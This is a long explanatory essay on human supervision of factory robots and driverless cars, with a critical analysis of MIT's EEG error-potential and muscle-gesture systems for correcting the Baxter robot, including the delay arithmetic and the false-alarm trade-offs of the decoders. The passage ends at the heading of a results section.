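# Human supervision of robots and the argument for intuitive oversight interfaces in factories and driverless cars

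## What supervising a robot involves, and the argument for effortless feedback

Robot arms, mobile factory robots, some construction machines and driverless cars do much of their work without anyone steering them, but people still give them tasks, monitor them and intervene when needed. Engineers call this supervisory control. The supervisor is a "human in the loop" if his or her input can change what the machine does while it is working, which rules out someone who only reads the logs the next morning.

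To take a nut off a bolt with a remote arm, an operator working by hand drives every movement with a joystick. A supervisor instead gives the arm a short program (grip the nut, turn it half a turn, pull, repeat if it has not come free) and watches it run, with a stop button in reach. If the supervisor's attention drifts, the arm keeps running the program whether or not it still fits the situation, whereas a joystick arm stops when its operator stops moving it. *The psychodynamics of human-machine interaction* compares the supervisor's position to working through a talented assistant. Monitoring becomes the main job, because the supervisor has to work out what state the system is in before deciding whether it needs help.

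Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at MIT, wrote several of the standard accounts of supervisory control, including a 1978 report on undersea vehicles with William Verplank. His *Teleoperation, Telepresence, and Telerobotics* traces part of the method's appeal to delay. By 1965 experimenters knew that people steer a distant arm or vehicle badly when the signal takes time to travel. Sending goals and leaving the details to the machine avoided the problem. It also helped where there was no transmission delay, because a gripper sometimes has to react faster than a distant person can to avoid a collision or a dropped object. So engineers handed over control partly because people were too slow, which is a little at odds with any plan to have people catch the machine's mistakes within a fraction of a second.

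In *Automation*, Sheridan divides supervision into six functions: planning, programming the machine, monitoring it, diagnosing problems, intervening, and learning from experience. The argument for effortless feedback, which roboticists at MIT made prominent in 2017, is about intervening.

### The 2017 argument

That year a team from MIT and Boston University built a system in which a robot changed its choice of object when an observer's brain activity marked the choice as wrong. In MIT News' *Brain-controlled robots*, Daniela Rus, who directed MIT's computer science and AI laboratory, asked readers to imagine instructing a robot instantly "without needing to type a command, push a button or even say a word". She said this would improve people's ability to supervise factory robots, driverless cars and technologies that nobody has invented yet. The team's paper, *Correcting Robot Mistakes in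 Real Time Using EEG Signals*, by Salazar-Gomez, DelPreto and colleagues, describes a more concrete case, in which a person supervises factory robots from a distance and conveys the message "stop" the moment a robot errs.

The system used electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. The team looked for the error-related potential (ErrP), a brief EEG pattern that appears when a person makes or observes a mistake. A program called a decoder then classified the recorded signal as "error" or "no error" and sent the result to the robot.

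Neither text lays the argument out in steps, but it needs four premises, and they are not equally well supported.

The argument for effortless feedback assumes that robots' errors can do serious harm, which few people would dispute. Salazar-Gomez and colleagues write that a missed error could break a process or injure a person. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues at Arizona State University make a parallel argument in *Alternative Modes of Interaction in Proximal Human-in-the-Loop Operation of Robots* (2017). They count at least four deaths among robots' human co-workers, from a Ford plant in Michigan in 1979 to a Volkswagen plant in Germany in 2015. But the Ford worker was gathering supplies when a robot's arm struck, and a supervisor's objection could have helped only if somebody was watching that arm.

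People also have to notice errors quickly. The evidence that they can is the ErrP, which researchers can typically detect within 500 milliseconds of a person observing a mistake. But this time is measured from the observation, so it doesn't show how often supervisors observe the mistakes that occur.

The argument also assumes that expressing a correction takes time and effort. MIT News makes this case against older brain interfaces, in which users had to think in a prescribed way or look at one of two bright lights to pick a command. Such methods can tax people who supervise navigation or construction. That criticism is reasonable, but it doesn't address buttons, and the 2017 experiment had no condition in which people pressed one. Chakraborti and colleagues do give a reason to avoid speech, which is that instructions in ordinary language are noisy and ambiguous. They propose safety helmets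 with built-in electrodes, an idea that is less far-fetched in a factory than elsewhere because an employer can require protective equipment.

Finally, and most importantly for the argument, removing the effort has to prevent harm. An easier channel will save people if supervisors often see and recognize an error but press the button too late. It will change little if they usually miss or misjudge the error, or if the machine fails even when they signal in time.

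### Commands and reactions

An explicit command is a deliberate instruction, such as a button press, a spoken word, a gesture or a typed order. Implicit feedback is information about a person's judgement that a machine reads from reactions the person did not intend as commands. Rus said the supervisor only has to "mentally agree or disagree" with the robot. The distinction depends on intent, not on whether the signal comes from the hands or the brain, so someone who stares at a flashing light to select "left" is giving an explicit command even though it is sent by EEG.

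Apart from any gain in speed, implicit feedback might reveal errors that people fail to report. *The Berlin Brain-Computer Interface*, a review of neurotechnology research, describes an experiment in which people watched short video clips and pressed a button when the picture quality dropped. For three participants, a decoder using only EEG could classify the trials in which the quality had dropped but the viewer had not noticed, with an average accuracy of 65%. This is a weak result from very few people, who were all looking at a screen and waiting for exactly this kind of change. Still, it suggests that a supervisor's brain may register an error even when the supervisor doesn't press the button.

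Effortless feedback has a drawback, which the same review illustrates with driving. Brain signals that precede a movement do not always match the final decision. A driver who is about to brake may see at the last moment that swerving is better, and cancel. With a pedal, the car brakes only after the driver has decided, but a decoder that acts on the early signal would brake before then. Some of the effort in pressing a button is time in which the person can still change their mind.

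### Five steps and their delays

An intervention has five steps:

1. The person notices the error.
2. The person judges that it calls for correction.
3. The person signals.
4. The machine decodes the signal.
5. The machine acts on it in time.

The total delay is the sum of the durations of the five steps. A car at 50 km/h covers 13.9 metres every second, so it travels another 1.4 metres for each tenth of a second spent on any step.

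MIT News reported that the brain-signal system could classify brain waves in 10 to 30 milliseconds, during which a car at 50 km/h travels less than half a metre. But the decoder first had to collect 800 milliseconds of EEG, starting when the robot's arm began to move. That window includes the time the person takes to notice and judge the movement. The result therefore arrives about 0.8 seconds after the movement starts, before the machine has begun to respond. In that time the car would travel about 11 metres.

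Braking with a foot pedal is about as fast. In *EEG-based emergency braking intention detection during simulated driving*, ten people took 763 milliseconds on average to brake after the brake lights of the car in front came on. That time includes noticing the lights, deciding, and moving the foot between pedals. The tasks are too different for a strict comparison, and the drivers were already looking at the right thing. Even so, "instantaneous" overstates the speed of a channel that takes 0.8 seconds.

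Other decoders are quicker. According to *The Berlin Brain-Computer Interface*, Haufe and colleagues combined EEG with EMG, the recording of muscles' electrical activity, in a driving simulator. They estimated that a system detecting the intention to brake would gain around 130 milliseconds over waiting for the pedal. The review puts this at 3.66 metres of braking distance at 100 km/h; at 50 km/h it is about 1.8 metres. That could spare a pedestrian, but it removes roughly a sixth of the 763-millisecond delay.

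Some of the delay in a robot's response to a person comes from the robot itself. *Smart Sensing and Adaptive Reasoning for Enabling Industrial Robots* points out that a robot's reaction time includes perception, motion planning and actuation, and that these delays add up. A small experiment in *Reactive Reinforcement Learning in Asynchronous Environments* isolates the robot's part of the delay. Four people watched a robot arm descend towards an egg and pressed a button to stop it as close to the egg as they dared. The researchers added a constant 50 milliseconds to represent the time a learning program needs to update its predictions, and compared how different algorithms handled the "stop". The person's signal was always the same button press, but whether the egg survived could still depend on how the software responded.

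When an error has a hard deadline, such as a gripper about to release a part over the wrong bin, a faster channel changes the outcome only if the deadline falls between the new total delay and the old one. If the channel saves 130 milliseconds, that gap is 130 milliseconds wide. A button works just as well if the supervisor has two seconds to act, and both channels are too slow if there are only 300 milliseconds. Braking is more forgiving, because every metre gained also lowers the speed of an impact. The gap is presumably much wider for a supervisor who would otherwise have to type an order, and the 2017 argument is most persuasive in that case.

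### What a decoder gets wrong

A button press needs almost no interpretation, but a brain signal needs a decoder, which can miss a real error or raise a false alarm by flagging a correct action. The decoder's sensitivity is the share of real errors it flags, and its specificity is the share of correct actions it leaves unflagged.

Designers can trade one against the other. The decoder of Salazar-Gomez and colleagues produced a number for each robot movement, and a threshold turned the number into a verdict. A lower threshold catches more errors and raises more false alarms. The team chose the threshold that minimised

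$$\text{cost} = \sqrt{0.7\,(1-\text{sensitivity})^2 + 0.3\,(1-\text{specificity})^2}$$

The weights of 0.7 and 0.3 penalize a missed error more than a false alarm, because a missed error could lead to injury. A hypothetical decoder with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.6 has a cost of 0.23, while one with the two figures reversed has a cost of 0.34. The first decoder therefore rates better, even though it raises more false alarms.

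That preference is reasonable if errors are common, but the formula doesn't account for how common they are, and a robot good enough to be put to work is right nearly all the time. Suppose it performs 1,000 actions and gets 10 wrong (these numbers are invented), and the decoder has a sensitivity and a specificity of 0.9. The decoder catches 9 of the 10 errors but also flags 99 of the 990 correct actions, so 11 of every 12 stops are needless. That share rises as the robot makes fewer errors.

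### Where the chain breaks

An intervention succeeds only if all five steps succeed, so its chance of success is the product of the five success rates, where each rate counts only the cases that reached that step. The rates in this table are invented to illustrate the arithmetic.

| Case | Notice | Judge | Signal | Decode | Act in time | Whole chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 40% |
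| Perfect signalling | 0.5 | 0.95 | 1.0 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 44% |
| Somewhat better noticing | 0.6 | 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 48% |
| Perfect signalling, weaker decoder | 0.5 | 0.95 | 1.0 | 0.70 | 0.98 | 33% |

Making the signalling step perfect raises success from 40% to 44%. Raising the chance of noticing from 0.5 to a still mediocre 0.6 improves success by twice as much. The last row shows a drawback of brain interfaces. Implicit feedback removes the effort of signalling but makes decoding harder, and in this example the decoder needs a sensitivity of 85.5% (0.9 times 0.95) just to match explicit signalling.

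If supervisors instead noticed 99% of errors but managed to signal only half of the ones they noticed, Rus would be right and the interface would be the main thing to fix. The argument therefore depends on which set of numbers is closer to real supervisory work. Psychologists had reasons to worry that supervisors would miss errors long before anyone proposed reading a supervisor's EEG.

*Ironies of Automation* (1983), by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, is the best-known statement of that worry. Bainbridge studied process plants and drew further examples from aircraft cockpits. She observed that designers automate what they can and leave the operator whatever they could not work out how to automate, which usually means monitoring the machine and taking over when it fails. Even a motivated person cannot keep effective watch for more than about half an hour when very little happens. The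 operator is also asked to check that the automatic controller is doing its job well, although the company installed it because it does the job better than the operator. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task", because if the computer decides faster than a person and weighs more factors, the person cannot verify its decisions in real time and can only judge whether they look acceptable.

Taking over is no easier. Skills fade without use, so a former expert who has spent months monitoring may handle the controls like a beginner when something unusual is wrong with the plant. Operators also need time to understand the current situation. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. A supervisor responding to an alarm has not had that time, and a quicker way of saying "stop" does not give them the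 understanding they lack.

Her remedies mostly bypass the interface between the person's judgement and the machine. Where someone must notice a rare event quickly, she wanted alarms, and if necessary alarms on the alarms, though she conceded that a person would then have to notice when the alarm system broke. She wanted machines to fail obviously, because a good automatic controller can compensate for a growing fault and so hide it until it is out of hand. Where shutting down is simple and cheap, she thought the machine should do it automatically. She also thought the response must be automatic for failures that unfold within a few seconds, and that if nobody can build a reliable one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, the plant should not be built. If she is right, the 2017 argument applies to a narrower range of errors, because the fastest ones need an automatic response and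 the slow ones leave a person time to press a button.

None of this shows that machines would be safer without supervisors, and Bainbridge did not think they would be. *The ironies of human factors* (2025), a reply to her paper, goes further and objects to treating people's variability as a liability at all. It argues that few of the usual safety measures would work if people did not adapt them to circumstances. If so, reading a supervisor's reactions may give a robot too little information. An ErrP decoder passes on a single bit, error or no error. This is enough for a robot with two options, which can switch to the other one, but a supervisor who has seen that the usual procedure no longer fits the situation has more to tell the machine.

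## Correcting a sorting robot with brain signals alone

The 2017 experiment tested implicit feedback under conditions where it should be most likely to work, with most of what makes supervision hard removed. The robot could only reach left or right. The observer knew the right answer before the robot moved and sat half a metre away from it, surrounded by curtains to keep out distractions.

### The error-related potential

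Salazar-Gomez and colleagues describe the ErrP as a short negative peak, a short positive peak and a longer negative tail. *Error-related Potential Variability* (Poole and Lee, 2023) puts the negative peak at 80 to 300 milliseconds after the error and the positive peak at 200 to 500. *Brain Responses During Robot-Error Observation* (Welke, Behncke and colleagues, 2017) summarizes earlier work that found the negative peak strongest over the front and centre of the scalp and the positive peak strongest further back.

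The positive peak seems to appear only when people are conscious of the error, while the earlier negative peak can appear even when they don't report one. The negative peak might therefore reveal an error the supervisor hasn't consciously noticed, but it is presumably also more likely to cause false alarms, because a small version of it often follows correct actions. Poole and Lee add that the positive peak grows with awareness, so a supervisor whose attention has drifted probably gives the decoder a weaker signal. That makes brain signals a less promising way to make up for poor monitoring.

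Brain interfaces that detect imagined movements often need several training phases to find people who can do it and teach them how. Interfaces that rely on flashing lights or symbols usually must repeat their prompts many times before the computer can identify one command. Salazar-Gomez and colleagues chose the ErrP because people produce it without training and its shape is similar from person to person.

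That similarity is clearest in averages over many trials. In a single trial, the ErrP is mixed with blinks, muscle activity, electrical interference and other brain activity. Yet the system has to decide from that one trial whether an ErrP occurred if it is to correct a robot that is about to grasp the wrong object.

### One trial with Baxter

The robot was Baxter, a humanoid made by Rethink Robotics. The observer wore a cap with 48 electrodes and looked at a point below the robot's arm, between two lights. Both lights flashed to get the observer's attention, and then one marked the correct target. Baxter picked a target at random. When the EEG was controlling the robot, the researchers set the odds so its first choice was right 70% of the time.

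Baxter began by moving its arm sideways, towards the target it had picked. The arm had been resting on a pushbutton switch, and the switch's release signalled to the EEG computer exactly when the movement started. The team considered this timing vital and found the switch more reliable than a software message.

The computer then collected 800 milliseconds of EEG. It filtered the signals, subtracted the average signal across all electrodes from each one, and kept nine electrodes over the centre of the head, where error-related activity is concentrated and blinks and muscle activity are less likely to interfere.

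A program reduced those nine traces to 199 numbers. It used two templates, the average of the trials in which the robot had erred and the average of those in which it had not. For each electrode, the program correlated the trace with both templates and took the difference, which gave nine numbers. The other 190 are covariances, which measure how signals vary together. The program reduced each template to five filtered traces, combined these ten with the nine from the current trial, and calculated the covariance of every pair. Nineteen traces have 19 × 20 / 2 = 190 distinct covariances, counting each trace's own variance.

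A linear model combined the 199 numbers into one score, which the computer compared with the team's deliberately cautious threshold. If the result was "error", Baxter switched to the other target and the face on its screen changed from neutral to embarrassed. Otherwise, Baxter reached forward to its original target.

Baxter therefore showed its choice before acting on it, so the decoder's delay did no harm. Computation made up at most 4% of that delay, so a faster computer would barely shorten it. In *ERP-XTTN*, Wyman and Hirshfield (2026) timed several decoders on a consumer processor at between 0.18 and 2.82 milliseconds per trial, but they too gave each decoder 800 milliseconds of EEG. The brain takes a few hundred milliseconds to produce an ErrP, and no processor can shorten that. A factory could likewise have its robots show each choice and wait before acting. Waiting the full 0.8 seconds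 would add about 13 minutes per 1,000 actions.

### Offline and online results

Twelve people took part, and only one had ever used an EEG system. Seven watched Baxter in the open-loop condition, knowing that their EEG had no effect on it. The other five were in the closed-loop condition, in which their EEG controlled the robot. The team excluded one of them because he had done the task in a meditative state, so the closed-loop results come from four men.

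A closed-loop session had four blocks of 50 trials. The team trained the decoder on the first block, then retrained it after each block. Baxter would have made about 15 wrong choices in the first block, which is very few examples of an error for a model with 199 inputs.

In the online results, the decoder classified each signal as it arrived and its verdict moved the robot. For the offline results, the team went back to the recordings and optimized the decoder's settings. They repeatedly trained it on nine tenths of the trials and tested it on the remaining tenth. This is an easier problem, because the decoder can learn from trials that happened after the one it is judging. All the accuracies that the team published are offline ones:

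| Offline analysis | Accuracy | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Baxter's first movement, closed-loop sessions | 64.17% | 56.49% |
| Baxter's first movement, open-loop sessions | 65.06% | 58.91% |
| Secondary errors, all | 73.99% | 58.16% |
| Secondary errors after a wrong first choice | 83.49% | 73.19% |
| Secondary errors after a right first choice | 86.51% | 58.41% |

The team estimated chance by shuffling the trial labels. The open-loop figure is puzzling because Baxter was right half the time in seven of the eight open-loop sessions, so one would expect chance to be near 50%. Salazar-Gomez and colleagues don't explain the difference.

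They give no accuracy for the online decoder, only a chart of the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a decoder scores a randomly chosen error higher than a randomly chosen correct action. An AUC of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. They say the online scores were lower than the offline ones, and the offline AUC was only 0.65. Welke and colleagues describe the online performance as "around chance level". This wasn't a hostile reading, since one of Welke's co-authors, Wolfram Burgard, was the outside expert who praised the project in MIT News.

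The system ran in real time with untrained people and no input except their ErrPs, but there is little evidence that its corrections helped.

### Secondary errors

The more promising result came from the decoder's mistakes. Sometimes it raised a false alarm when Baxter had picked the right target, and the robot switched to the wrong one. It also missed some of Baxter's errors, so the robot carried on to the wrong target. In both cases the observer saw the robot fail to follow his judgement, which produced a second ErrP that the team called a secondary error.

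The average secondary ErrP was about twice as large as the first and varied less in shape from person to person. Salazar-Gomez and colleagues think this is because the observer is actively engaged and expects the robot to obey. The 86.51% accuracy is for cases where Baxter's first choice was right, which were the most common and so also gave the decoder more examples to learn from.

None of this affected the robot during the experiment, because the team analysed secondary errors only afterwards. One obstacle was that the arm was already in the air when the second movement began, so no switch could mark the moment and the team had to estimate it from the usual interval after lift-off. Stephanie Gil, one of the researchers, told MIT News that she expected accuracy to rise above 90% once the system could recognize secondary errors in real time.

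A second check also takes longer. If it needs another 800 milliseconds of EEG, the final result comes at least 1.6 seconds after the first movement and is useful only if the robot can still undo what it has done. The delay matters little for a robot choosing between two objects on a table, but more for one that has already started to drill. The same laboratory took up drilling in a later system that used hand gestures.

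### When corrections make the robot worse

An accuracy above chance does not mean that the robot benefits. Suppose that a robot's first choice is right with probability $p$, and that it changes its choice whenever the decoder flags an error. It ends up right if it chose correctly and the decoder left it alone, or if it chose wrongly and the decoder caught it:

$$P(\text{right}) = p \times \text{specificity} + (1-p) \times \text{sensitivity}$$

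This is higher than $p$ only if

$$\frac{\text{sensitivity}}{1-\text{specificity}} > \frac{p}{1-p}$$

The left side is the rate at which the decoder flags errors divided by the rate at which it flags correct actions. The right side is the odds that the robot was right to begin with. At $p = 0.7$ the decoder has to flag errors at least 2.3 times as often as correct actions, and at $p = 0.99$ at least 99 times as often.

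If the decoder's sensitivity and specificity are equal, the robot's final accuracy equals that rate, regardless of its initial accuracy. When both are 0.7, the robot ends up 70% accurate, which is an improvement if it was guessing but much worse if it was nearly perfect.

Salazar-Gomez and colleagues define accuracy as how often Baxter ultimately makes the correct selection. With the decoder this was 64%, while Baxter's first choices in the closed-loop sessions were right 70% of the time by design, so a robot that ignored its observer would have done about six points better. The team doesn't make this comparison, which is inferred from their offline figures for four people. It is also a little unfair, because the decoder's threshold was deliberately set to accept extra false alarms in order to catch more errors. On the same basis, using secondary errors would have raised Baxter's accuracy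 to about 74%, slightly better than with no observer.

A robot in regular use would be much harder to improve. If it made one error in 1,000 actions, a decoder that recognized 70% of errors and 70% of correct actions would catch 0.7 errors on average and raise about 300 false alarms. If the robot switched its choice every time the decoder signaled an error, its success rate would fall from 99.9% to 70%.

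### Stopping instead of switching

Switching is an unforgiving response, because each false alarm turns a right choice into a wrong one. The supervisor in the factory example wanted to convey "stop", and a needless stop usually costs less than an error. Let $B$ be the harm that a stop averts when the robot really is wrong, and $C$ the cost of a needless stop. The decoder then does more good than harm if

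$$\frac{\text{sensitivity}}{1-\text{specificity}} > \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{C}{B}$$

Switching is the special case in which $B$ and $C$ are equal. For a single action, the robot should stop whenever the probability of an error, given the EEG, is above $C/(B+C)$. When $B$ and $C$ are equal, it should stop if the action is more likely wrong than right. If averting an error is worth as much as avoiding 99 needless stops, it should stop whenever the probability of an error is above 1%.

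This makes the decoder with both rates at 0.7 look better, but only within limits. With one error per 1,000 actions, the decoder is useful if averting an error is worth more than about 428 needless stops. If each stop loses ten seconds of production, averting an error has to be worth at least 71 minutes. Once it is worth more than about 2,300 needless stops, even the actions the decoder leaves unflagged are too risky. The robot should then stop before every action, which means nobody should be running it. Bainbridge reached a similar conclusion about plants whose failures are too fast to catch and too serious to accept.

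The calculation leaves out the effect of 300 false alarms on the supervisor's patience. It also leaves out a possible remedy, since a needless stop may itself provoke an ErrP. Lopes-Dias, Sburlea and Müller-Putz (2019) used this effect in *Online asynchronous decoding of error-related potentials*. Fifteen people steered a robot arm towards a target with their right hand, and in 30% of the trials the arm halted unexpectedly. When the decoder detected an ErrP after the halt, the person regained control and could finish the movement. A factory system might likewise resume work when it detects this reaction to a stop.

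### Better decoders

The decoder of Lopes-Dias and colleagues also had no equivalent of Baxter's switch. It searched the EEG continuously, because in real work nobody knows in advance when an error will happen. Its average sensitivity online was 70% and its specificity 86.8%.

Other laboratories have reported better results. Kim, Maurus and colleagues (2022), in *Continuous ErrP detections during multimodal human-robot interaction*, had nine people watch a simulated robot that announced which tool it would select and then pointed at one, sometimes the wrong one. The decoder reached an average balanced accuracy (the mean of sensitivity and specificity) of 91%. But the researchers scored it only during a two-second period when the arm's direction was already unambiguous, so the figure doesn't include false alarms during the rest of the movement. They also didn't use the detections to correct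 the robot. *Intrinsic interactive reinforcement learning*, which is about training robots with ErrPs, reported 90% for online detection with a real robot.

*Detection of tactile-based error-related potentials (ErrPs) in human-robot interaction* reports the highest rates, with an average sensitivity of 95.9% and specificity of 99.2% across eight people. In the main sessions, they had to make a movement once they recognized an error, so the decoder may have partly learned to detect preparation for that movement.

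The table applies the arithmetic to these rates, treating each of the 1,000 actions as one trial. This understates false alarms for a continuous decoder, which has more opportunities to produce them.

| Decoder | Sensitivity | Specificity | Switching helps only if the robot is right less often than | False alarms in 1,000 actions with one error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example | 70% | 70% | 70% | 300 |
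| Lopes-Dias and colleagues | 70% | 86.8% | 84% | 132 |
| *Detection of tactile-based error-related potentials (ErrPs) in human-robot interaction* | 95.9% | 99.2% | 99.2% | 8 |

Many factories could tolerate eight needless stops to catch roughly one error, but it is unclear whether similar rates would hold outside the conditions that produced them.

Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026) tested one such condition in *Decoding Error-Related Potentials under Multisensory Feedback with Varying Congruency*. Twelve people watched an agent move through a maze on a screen and pressed a button when it went against an arrow. In some trials a tone or a vibration also indicated whether the move was right, and in others it indicated the opposite. Such misleading signals are presumably not rare on a noisy factory floor. The team's best decoder was 82% accurate with the arrow alone and 91% accurate when the arrow,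 tone and vibration all agreed. Its accuracy was 88% with a tone that agreed with the arrow and 82% with a misleading tone.

These percentages probably overstate the decoder's ability to detect errors. For errors, the researchers used the EEG from 0.2 seconds before the button press to 0.4 seconds after it. Correct moves had no button press, so they used the moment when the agent reached the junction as the reference point instead. The decoder could therefore score well partly by detecting whether someone was pressing a button. It also needs EEG recorded up to 0.4 seconds after the press, so a machine that responded directly to the button would have reacted sooner.

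### New people and new tasks

Most of these decoders were trained on data from the same person they were later tested on, and some people are much easier to decode than others. Balanced accuracy ranged from 80% to 97% in the experiment by Kim and colleagues, and from 73% to 98% with the real robot in *Intrinsic interactive reinforcement learning*. An employer who relied on such a system would have to screen supervisors by their EEG or accept that the robots respond badly to some of them.

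A decoder that works on people it wasn't trained on would avoid the calibration session but be somewhat less accurate. *A generic error-related potential classifier based on simulated subjects* describes an early attempt by Iturrate and colleagues, who trained a decoder on three people and tested it on a fourth. The decoder averaged 70% accuracy, compared with 76% for a baseline decoder.

In a stricter and more recent test, Wyman and Hirshfield trained each decoder on everyone in a dataset except one person and tested it on that person. They used only three electrodes and a filter that would also work in real time. The best AUC was 0.858 in a dataset of eleven people and 0.792 in another of six. Both are well above the 0.65 that Salazar-Gomez and colleagues got by training on each person's own data, but the tasks differ too much to say how much of the gain is due to the decoders. Scores again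 varied widely between people, with a standard deviation of about 0.1.

They also found that the EEG in false alarms looked more like the EEG in correctly detected errors than like the EEG in correct actions. This must be partly circular, since a decoder flags whatever looks like an error. But it is also consistent with some false alarms being real reactions to something other than a mistake by the robot, which a better decoder would not remove.

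Calibrating on the job is also difficult because good robots make too few mistakes for the decoder to learn from. At one error per 1,000 actions, a supervisor would have to watch about 15,000 actions to provide the 15 examples that Baxter's decoder started with. So somebody has to stage errors, probably in a simpler task, and the decoder then has to transfer from that task to the real one.

Poole and Lee measured how much this reduces accuracy. Nine people wore an inexpensive four-electrode headset during two tasks, one in which a square moved towards a goal and one in which a ball had to avoid obstacles. In each task they sometimes played and sometimes watched a computer play. When the researchers moved a decoder to a different task, or from playing to watching, balanced accuracy typically fell by 5 to 8 points, but a decoder trained on the players' own collisions lost far more. In both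 tasks, errors were also harder to decode when people watched than when they played. Supervisors mostly watch, so their ErrPs are likely to be harder to decode.

The kind of error also matters. Welke and colleagues showed people videos of a robot arm that either poured juice into a cup or spilled it, and of robots that did or didn't manage to pick up a ball. Even with 128 electrodes in a shielded cabin, their best average accuracy was 62% for the juice and 53% for the ball, where guessing gives 50%. They cite 80% as a benchmark for a useful ErrP decoder. Decoding was difficult partly because natural errors have no exact starting point. People may also react more strongly to spilled juice than to a missed ball, which could explain the gap between the two results.

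Other evidence also shows that the size of a mistake affects the signal. Iwane, Sobolewski and colleagues (2023), in *EEG error-related potentials encode magnitude of errors and individual perceptual thresholds*, found that ErrPs reflect both how large an error is and how well the individual can perceive it. Their decoder worked across sessions and for errors of different sizes. The MIT team hoped to use the signal's variation with error size to let a robot choose among more than two options. This variation also means that a supervisor's brain will probably produce a weaker signal for a slightly misaligned part than for a dropped one, although people are more likely to miss the misaligned part.

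Some uses of ErrPs are less exposed to these problems. *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals* (2025) used them to train a simulated robot arm, so no single decoded signal had to decide an action. People who cannot press a button or speak also have much more to gain from a mediocre decoder than a factory supervisor does. They may have no other way to signal an error, while the supervisor can press a stop button that needs no calibration. In *Online asynchronous detection of error-related potentials* (2020), people with spinal cord injuries used a decoder trained on the EEG of able-bodied people.

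## Stopping a drilling robot with brain signals and redirecting it with gestures

In the sorting experiment, an ErrP was enough to correct Baxter because there were only two targets. With three targets, ruling out the first choice still leaves two possibilities. The MIT team's next system therefore used the ErrP only to stop the robot. The supervisor then picked the right target with wrist gestures. A gesture could also interrupt the robot at any time, in case the decoder missed the error.

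DelPreto, Salazar-Gomez and colleagues described the system in *Plug-and-Play Supervisory Control Using Muscle and Brain Signals* (2018) and extended their analysis of the same experiment in a 2020 journal paper with the same title. Seven people, who needed no experience with such interfaces, supervised Baxter as it moved an unplugged power drill to one of three places on a mock aircraft fuselage. Boeing paid for part of the work.

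### One wrong choice on the fuselage

The supervisor sat behind Baxter wearing an EEG cap and two pairs of electrodes on the right forearm to record EMG. Each of the three targets had a light. All the lights blinked, and then one came on briefly to mark where the robot should drill. Suppose it was the right-hand one. Baxter again had a 70% chance of choosing correctly, but this time it began to move towards the left-hand target.

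The EEG recording worked as in the sorting experiment. If the decoder found an ErrP, Baxter stopped and the light at the left-hand target came on to show the robot's current choice. The supervisor bent the right hand outwards at the wrist, and the light moved to the middle target. A second gesture moved it to the right-hand target. The system had no "confirm" gesture, so it treated a choice as final after 3.5 seconds without another gesture. The lights then went out and Baxter moved the drill to the right-hand target.

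If the decoder missed the ErrP, the arm kept going towards the left-hand target until the supervisor gestured. That first gesture stopped the arm and moved the selection one place. A supervisor who accidentally chose the wrong target could interrupt again in the same way.

A false alarm did less harm than in the sorting task, because Baxter stopped with the correct target selected and the supervisor presumably only had to leave the selection alone. When setting the decoder's threshold in 2017, the team had penalized missed errors more than false alarms, but for the drilling task it weighted them equally. The papers don't explain the change, though a missed error is less serious when the supervisor can still correct it with a gesture.

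### The case for using both signals

DelPreto and colleagues wanted to combine "fast passive detection and reliable active correction". Muscle signals require a deliberate movement, but they are easier to detect than ErrPs and can show which way the robot should go. In MIT News' *How to control robots with brainwaves and hand gestures*, Rus said that adding muscle signals let people direct the robot in space "with much more nuance and specificity".

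The EEG decoder checked only the first 0.8 seconds of each movement, while the gesture decoder ran continuously. The EEG decoder therefore could not have caught an arm that started correctly and then drifted. But a supervisor produces an ErrP without deciding to act, which could help when they see an error and hesitate.

But movement disturbs EEG, so the team told supervisors not to gesture between 0.2 and 0.8 seconds after the arm started moving. Someone who saw the mistake immediately therefore had to wait for the EEG recording to finish before gesturing. This is hard to reconcile with DelPreto's statement to MIT News that "the machine adapts to you, and not the other way around".

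### Decoders trained on other people

"Plug-and-play" means that the system works for a new supervisor without any training data from that person. Each supervisor began with about five minutes of practice gestures, but the team used these only to train the decoders for later participants. The team trained the first supervisor's gesture decoder on data from three earlier people and the seventh's on data from nine.

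DelPreto and colleagues kept the EEG decoder the same throughout because they wanted some faulty classifications for people to correct with gestures. Its training data came from three people according to the 2018 paper, but from three sessions with two people according to the 2020 paper. Either way, this is very little data for a signal that varies so much between people.

Plug-and-play worked much better for gestures. In the 2020 paper, DelPreto and colleagues trained gesture decoders on every possible group of one to nine people and tested them on the people left out. Decoders trained on one person did worst, but adding people beyond two brought no consistent improvement. Decoders trained on nine people correctly recognized a single gesture in 91.2% of trials on average.

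The choice of people for the training data seemed to matter more than their number. The team sorted the recorded gestures into groups with similar muscle signals, then chose people until the training data covered every group. This took about four people and gave an average of 94.4%. The team acknowledges that the sample is small, but an employer might need recordings from only a handful of workers to build a gesture decoder for the rest.

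Brain signals have proved harder to work with. *Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control* (2025) notes that many ErrP systems still require calibration for each user or adjustment of the decoder during use. It also criticizes the practice of reducing ErrPs to a yes-or-no trigger, because this discards information about how strong the evidence of an error is. With that information, a drilling robot could, for instance, slow down when the evidence is weak and stop when it is strong.

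### Why a gesture took 1.1 seconds

The system recognized left gestures 1.15 seconds after they began and right gestures after 1.09 seconds. The gestures lasted about 0.8 seconds, so the robot responded after the hand had finished moving.

Most of this delay came from how the decoder worked. Eighty times a second, a small neural network classified the latest 1.2 seconds of muscle activity as a left gesture, a right gesture or neither. The team trained it to respond only when a gesture was near the middle of that window, using copies of each recorded gesture shifted in time. They labeled copies shifted by up to 0.1 seconds as gestures and those shifted by 0.4 to 0.5 seconds as "no gesture".

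The midpoint of a 0.8-second gesture comes 0.4 seconds after the gesture starts and reaches the middle of the window 0.6 seconds later. The system also required at least 60% of the last 12 classifications to agree, which could add as much as 0.1 seconds. Together, these delays total up to 1.1 seconds, very close to the measured delay.

Waiting for agreement made the decoder more reliable. When a hand returns to rest, the opposing muscles contract, and a decoder that didn't wait might misclassify this as a gesture in the other direction. The agreement rule also prevented the system from counting one gesture several times. In tests where lights prompted each gesture, the decoder gave exactly one correct result in 92.8% of trials. Without the rule, the figure would have been only 77.7%.

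A button has neither problem, because it registers a press immediately and does nothing when the finger lifts.

### Results with seven supervisors

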